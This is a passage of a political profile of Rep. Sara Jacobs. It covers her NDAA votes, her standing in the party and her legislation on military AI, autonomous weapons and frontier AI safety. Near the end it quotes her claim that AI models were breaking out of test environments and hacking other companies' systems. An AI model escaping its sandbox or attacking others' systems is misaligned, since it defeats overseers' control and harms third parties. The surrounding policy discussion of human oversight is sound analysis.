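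Jacobs won a provision in the House Armed Services Committee's bill that would make the Pentagon share its investigation with Congress and publish an unclassified version. If the provision became law before the investigation ended, the Pentagon would have to publish the findings whatever they were. But the Pentagon could still classify the most important parts, and her office's summary mentions no penalty for delay. The previous year's NDAA included such a penalty for a different set of strikes, withholding a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until Congress received unedited videos of the administration's strikes on boats in Latin America.

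### Winning provisions and voting against the bill

Jacobs wrote the Minab provision into a bill that she then voted against. She had done much the same three times in the previous eighteen months, for reasons that changed with the bills and the administration.

In December 2024 she opposed the final fiscal 2025 NDAA over health care. The bill banned gender-affirming care for service members' dependents, and it left out her bipartisan provision to have TRICARE, the military's health plan, cover in vitro fertilization. She said she was proud of what the bill did for military families but argued that restricting their health care would hurt recruitment when ships in San Diego were already short of crew (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2024).

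By July 2025 her main concern was President Trump's use of troops inside the United States, particularly in Los Angeles. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps federal troops out of law enforcement, and the Insurrection Act is the main exception. Jacobs wanted the fiscal 2026 NDAA to tighten the rules in both. When the committee's Republicans refused, she voted against the bill. Her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2025) gives her reasons and a long list of provisions she had won.

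She voted against the final version of that bill in December 2025, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against FY26 NDAA* (2025) lists her objections. She called the bill's $901 billion authorization "disgusting" when families were struggling to pay for basic needs. She said the bill did too little about domestic deployments and "next to nothing" about the boat strikes, which she described as murder. She also objected to weaker oversight of military purchasing, a transgender sports ban at the service academies, and Speaker Mike Johnson's removal of IVF coverage.

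In June 2026 Jacobs again voted no in committee, this time on a fiscal 2027 defense bill that endorsed $1.15 trillion. According to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2026), the bill placed no constraints on Trump's use of the military at home, in Iran or off Venezuela. She also cited his threats to send troops to polling places and to invade Greenland and Cuba.

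The provisions she wins in committee tend to be cut or weakened before the bill becomes law. In July 2025, the committee's bill included IVF coverage, a monthly payment of $400 for service members separated from their families, and a "right to repair," which would have made contractors hand over the parts and technical data that troops need to fix their own equipment. The final bill reduced the payment to $300 and dropped the other two provisions. The committee's 2026 bill included IVF coverage and the right to repair again, but the final law could still omit them.

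The lists from her office also give her too much of the credit. One provision she "secured" in December 2025 was the repeal of the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq, which members of both parties had pushed for years. Her office also lists the right to repair among her wins in 2026, but Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the bill already had some language on it and that Maggie Goodlander, a New Hampshire Democrat, offered the amendment to strengthen it. Jacobs may well have worked on these provisions, but "secured" makes them sound like hers alone.

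The first argument for voting yes is that the bill included provisions Jacobs wanted. The fiscal 2026 law repealed the old war authorizations, raised pay for separated families, provided $400 million in security aid for Ukraine and put pressure on the defense secretary to hand over the strike videos. None of this would have happened if the bill had failed. Republicans also have less reason to accept Democratic amendments if Democrats will oppose the bill anyway. The committee approved the 2026 bill by 44 to 12, so even if every no vote came from a Democrat, more than half of the committee's Democrats must have supported it. Their votes helped keep the process bipartisan, which benefited Jacobs's provisions.

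Her best answer is that a party has no way to demand limits on how a president uses troops if it always votes yes. If the deployments are unlawful, a provision on child care does not make up for them. But twelve votes were too few to force any concession. Jacobs knew that her provisions would move ahead even if she voted no, so her votes were a protest that risked fairly little.

Jacobs has been willing to vote for a bill with parts she opposes when she thought the rest mattered more. In April 2024 she signed a letter asking President Biden to stop transferring weapons to Israel. Two weeks later she voted for a $26 billion package that included military aid to Israel, because it also paid for humanitarian aid to Gaza, which she could not in good conscience vote against.

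### Standing in the party

Jacobs has held several party leadership posts despite voting against defense bills. In late 2022 House Democrats elected her caucus leadership representative, a position reserved for members in their first five terms. At 33, she was the youngest member of the leadership. In January 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, appointed her parliamentarian of the Steering and Policy Committee, which she had joined as a freshman. The parliamentarian interprets and applies the rules of the House Democratic Caucus, which includes all House Democrats. Jacobs was also a regional vice chair of the party's House campaign committee for the 2026 elections.

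Democrats won all five of San Diego County's congressional seats in November 2026, including Jacobs's (Horton, 2026, *How Democrats took over San Diego’s congressional delegation*, Times of San Diego). They also won control of the House.

By then Jacobs was running for vice chair of the caucus, the sixth-ranking post in the Democratic leadership. On November 18 she lost to Lauren Underwood of Illinois by 143 votes to 118. Horton (2026) called the contest tight and contentious in *Though viewed as favorite, Jacobs loses bid for vice chair*.

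Jacobs's wealth came up again after the vote. Leak (2026), in *Working-class Underwood tops multimillionaire Jacobs in contest for vice chair*, a commentary for San Diego Jewish World, contrasted Underwood's nursing career with Jacobs's "tech-dynasty privilege" and took the result as a sign that biography matters to Democrats trying to win back working-class and middle-class voters. The candidates' backgrounds may have swayed some members, but the ballot was secret, and leadership races also depend on friendships, regional loyalties and favors owed. The result is weak evidence of what House Democrats want, since thirteen members switching sides would have reversed it.

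The new majority could still give Jacobs more power. *List of Democrats Who Voted Against Hakeem Jeffries for House Speaker* (Skinner, Mesa and Miller, 2026) reports that the caucus nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 to 11 the same day, and that the House will vote when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Ranking members often become chairs when their party takes control, so Jacobs is well placed to lead the Africa subcommittee. The decision may take a while. In 2023 her election as ranking member was not announced until February 9, more than a month into the new Congress. As chair, she could hold her own hearings on the UAE and on security aid.

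## What she has done about military AI

Jacobs has worked on military AI mainly by adding provisions to the yearly defense bills. Two are now law, and several more are in the House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. She has also helped write a separate bill on autonomous weapons and a draft bill on civilian AI.

Most of the military measures build on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The directive permits them but calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and it requires senior officials to review some weapons before the military develops or fields them. The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023 and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel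 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

### The nuclear provision of 2024

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Wikipedia credits Jacobs with writing the provision into law and calls it a ban on AI nuclear launches, but it is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and withholds no money. The advocacy group Encode notes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the military may still use AI for early warning and strategic communications.

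Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had proposed something much closer to a ban in 2023. His bill, summarized in LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control," but it did not get out of committee. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a categorical ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee would have had little reason to do that if section 1638 were already a ban.

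Section 1638 probably changed little in practice, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes or approves the decision. But the law is harder to undo, because an administration can drop a promise like that without Congress.

Jacobs's share of the credit is also smaller than Wikipedia suggests. Encode names Senator Ed Markey, Lieu and Jacobs as the provision's "congressional champions" and says it helped develop the wording with staff from both Armed Services committees. Encode lobbied for the measure, so it has some reason to overstate its own part. Of the three lawmakers, only Jacobs sat on an Armed Services committee, so she was the best placed to get the language into the bill. She then voted against the final NDAA over its health care provisions.

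### Notice of waivers

Her provision in the fiscal 2026 NDAA is narrower than section 1638, but it binds the Pentagon. The defense secretary must tell Congress within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to her office. A waiver lets the Pentagon skip most of the directive's senior review when there is an urgent military need.

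The rule gives Congress information but no power to block a waiver, and the military could use a weapon for a month before Congress heard about it. It also depends on the directive staying roughly as it is. If the rewrite that Trump ordered removes the senior review, there will be no waivers to report.

Jacobs's office also credits her with fending off efforts in that year's bill to weaken the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons work before troops depend on them. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

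### The fiscal 2027 provisions

The House Armed Services Committee approved five of Jacobs's AI provisions in June 2026, by her office's count. The table follows her office's summary.

| Subject | What the Pentagon would have to do |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Adopt policies that identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems |
| Incidents | Report, track, analyze and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department |
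| Training | Teach operators when to rely on, question or override what an AI system tells them |
| Definitions | Set common categories for the AI systems on its shared platforms, including AI agents |
| Nuclear launch | Follow existing law on human involvement in launches when it updates its rules on AI and force |

All five would be binding if they became law, but they mostly require the Pentagon to write policies and let it decide how strict those policies are. Liang describes the House bill as sparer than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. For example, the House's nuclear provision falls well short of the Senate's prohibition. The "existing law" it refers to is presumably section 1638, so it would turn a general statement of policy into an instruction to the people who write the Pentagon's rules.

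The incident program is probably the most useful of the five. Jacobs had earlier proposed a way for service members to report faulty AI, and the program broadens that idea. It would cover AI from development and purchasing through use in the field, including mistakes that come from how people and machines work together. If one unit found that its software mistook ambulances for military trucks, for example, other units using the same software could learn of the problem before it affected them.

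In August Jacobs introduced the program as a separate bill with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. "When AI fails at the Pentagon, the consequences can be deadly," she said in her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). The House had already passed the provision in its NDAA, so the separate bill served mostly as publicity and as a second chance if the negotiators dropped the provision.

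Jacobs also submitted an amendment in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that would make defense officials disclose whether and how they had used generative AI to prepare any report or briefing for Congress. Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee chooses which ones reach the floor.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

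Jacobs's most ambitious measure on military AI is a bill she introduced in July 2026 with Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia, the lead sponsor, and Republican Tom Barrett of Michigan. The House also lists Democrat Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as an original sponsor, and referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee.

One of the bill's main requirements appeared first in Jacobs's NDAA provisions. Her office's June summary describes policies to identify the commanders or operators "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force, and the July bill contains the same phrase. The phrase came either from her provision or from a common draft, and in either case she probably did more than cosponsor the bill.

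Barrett had also been working on the problem. On June 16 he drafted an NDAA amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), that would have prohibited the use of AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment." The defense secretary could have waived the prohibition by finding an imminent threat to national security, but would have had to tell Congress within five days.

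A week later Barrett revised the amendment. The new version dropped the waiver, so the secretary could no longer suspend the rule, and put the rule in title 10, the permanent body of law on the armed forces. But it also tied the rule to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation," so the Pentagon could change what the rule meant by rewriting the directive.

| | Barrett, June 16 | Barrett, June 23 | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, July |
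|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons | Same | Any force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems |
| Standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Same | Human command responsibility |
| Exceptions | Waiver for an imminent threat | None | Missile defense and similar systems |
| Second source for targets | No | No | Yes, for five years |
| Source of the definition of an autonomous weapon | The directive | The directive or its successor | The bill itself |

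The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), has its own definition and its own list of duties, so a new directive could not cancel them. The Pentagon would have to set up procedures that do three things:

1. Identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force.
2. Provide "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever someone decides to use a system to kill.
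3. For the first five years, have a commander or operator verify any target with a second source or with data that AI did not exclusively generate.

An example from Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) helps show what would change. A commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack enemy armored vehicles inside a fixed area for an hour. The commander sets the boundaries, the kinds of target, the level of confidence the system needs before it fires, and the procedure for calling it off. Under the current directive, this could well count as an appropriate level of human judgment, even if nobody looks at each vehicle before the weapon attacks it.

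The bill would first require the commander to know clearly who authorized the mission, who is watching it and who can stop it, but many units would already know this. The second duty might not change much either, because the word "or" lets the Pentagon choose the loosest of the three options. An operator who watches the mission and can abort it arguably provides "oversight" without approving any individual strike.

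The bill's third duty would require a person to verify "any target" with other evidence, but the weapon picks its targets after launch. The commander would therefore have to confirm each vehicle beforehand, perhaps with a scout's report, or have the weapon wait while someone checked. If it waited every time, it would no longer be working autonomously. So for five years this duty could impose most of the human control that the second duty leaves optional.

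The check would also apply to software that only suggests targets to people, since the bill covers "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems as well as autonomous weapons. An officer given a list of buildings by such a program would need other evidence before ordering a strike on any of them. This could matter more than the rules for autonomous weapons, because a person who is nominally in control can still approve a machine's mistake. Investigators are still examining whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike.

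The wording of the check is loose, though. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the second source as "non-AI," but the bill excludes only data that AI generated "exclusively." An AI-written intelligence report that an analyst had lightly edited might pass. The bill also does not define an AI-enabled system, which leaves the Pentagon considerable room to decide which software the bill covers.

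The sponsors have described the bill as stricter than it is. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said it would ensure that a human "always remains in the loop." Jacobs was more careful, saying that humans should be "meaningfully involved" before the military uses these systems for lethal force. She cited the practical risks of civilian casualties, friendly fire, unintended escalation and decisions based on faulty data. Beyer also argued that machines cannot understand morality or the value of a human life.

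### How much human judgment is appropriate

Critics of the current policy argue that "appropriate levels of human judgment" could mean almost anything. In a June letter to the leaders of both Armed Services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and two other advocacy groups wrote that the phrase has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. The groups wanted a human operator to approve every target, with enough time and information to make a real decision.

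The US government has defended the phrase in UN talks on autonomous weapons by arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, a defense-technology executive, make a fuller case for flexibility in the Small Wars Journal article. Poynton, at least, has a commercial interest in the outcome. They support human responsibility but argue that the most useful decisions may come well before the weapon fires, because someone who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to click "approve" adds little.

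That is a good argument against a rule that only requires a click, but a weaker one against the bill, which does not require a click, as they acknowledge. It also partly supports the second-source check, because the check requires evidence and not just a signature. But the check takes time. A tank may have moved by the time someone confirms it, and an enemy that skips the check could fire first.

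Wesley and Poynton also compare human and machine accuracy. They cite a retired general's recollection that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms scored about 98.8% on recognition tasks. These figures do not show that the algorithms would do better in combat, because the first is a passing mark, the second is a test result, and neither test included smoke, decoys or civilians. A faulty algorithm can also repeat the same mistake on every weapon that runs it.

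Their article gives an example from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries fired on allied aircraft in two incidents in Iraq and killed three crew members. A Pentagon review blamed a chain of problems that included poor identification, confusing displays and operators' trust in the system. The July bill exempts missile defense because incoming missiles may leave no time for approval. That reason is sensible, but the exemption means the bill would not cover the kind of system involved in those deaths.

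The bill would at least produce some evidence on this dispute, because it would require the Pentagon to report to Congress within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress could loosen the rules if the delays were serious, while minor delays would make it harder to argue for letting the target check expire after five years.

The definition of autonomous weapons is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them. The July bill largely copies the directive's existing definition into law, which would stop the Pentagon from narrowing it but also make it slower to fix.

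### The unfinished fiscal 2027 NDAA

The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text. The NDAA appears unfinished as of early December. Congress often completes it that month, and the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

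Jacobs's incident program has the best chance of surviving, because the Senate committee's version also sets up a repository for AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Senate's wording on human control is stronger than the House's. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies what weapons must have, including a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. Some of what Jacobs wants may therefore become law through the Senate's text.

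The Senate provisions come largely from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Liang links Congress's interest to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The dispute showed how much the limits on military AI then depended on a supplier's terms.

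Axios called the NDAA the most likely way to pass any such limits. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act was introduced less than a week before the House passed its NDAA, so the bill's best chance this year is in the negotiations with the Senate. Otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again in January.

### The SAFE AI Act

On November 19, 2026, Jacobs extended this work to civilian AI by releasing an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The act would set federal safety requirements for frontier AI, the most capable models. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and could face civil penalties for violations. The government could use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

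"No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office. She complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. She called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," because states could adopt stronger protections.

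The three released a discussion draft, a full text for public comment, on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. It goes further than Jacobs's military measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

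The draft also covers AI systems that help build better AI systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the office could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress and the only bipartisan one.

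They mainly criticize the schedule. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. New agencies need time to hire testers and write standards, but at the current pace of AI development, companies could release several generations of models before the regular safety tests began, leaving the government to rely on emergency orders.

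Jacobs has a larger part in the SAFE AI Act than in the autonomous weapons bill, and her office lists her first among its three sponsors. In her statements on the AI bills, she argues from the danger of AI failures and the need for outside oversight, and does not mention her UNICEF data job or her work at the State Department. The sponsors have not yet formally introduced the act, and in November they were still asking experts for advice on the text. A Democratic House should be more receptive to it in January, but the Senate would also have to pass it and President Trump would have to sign it.
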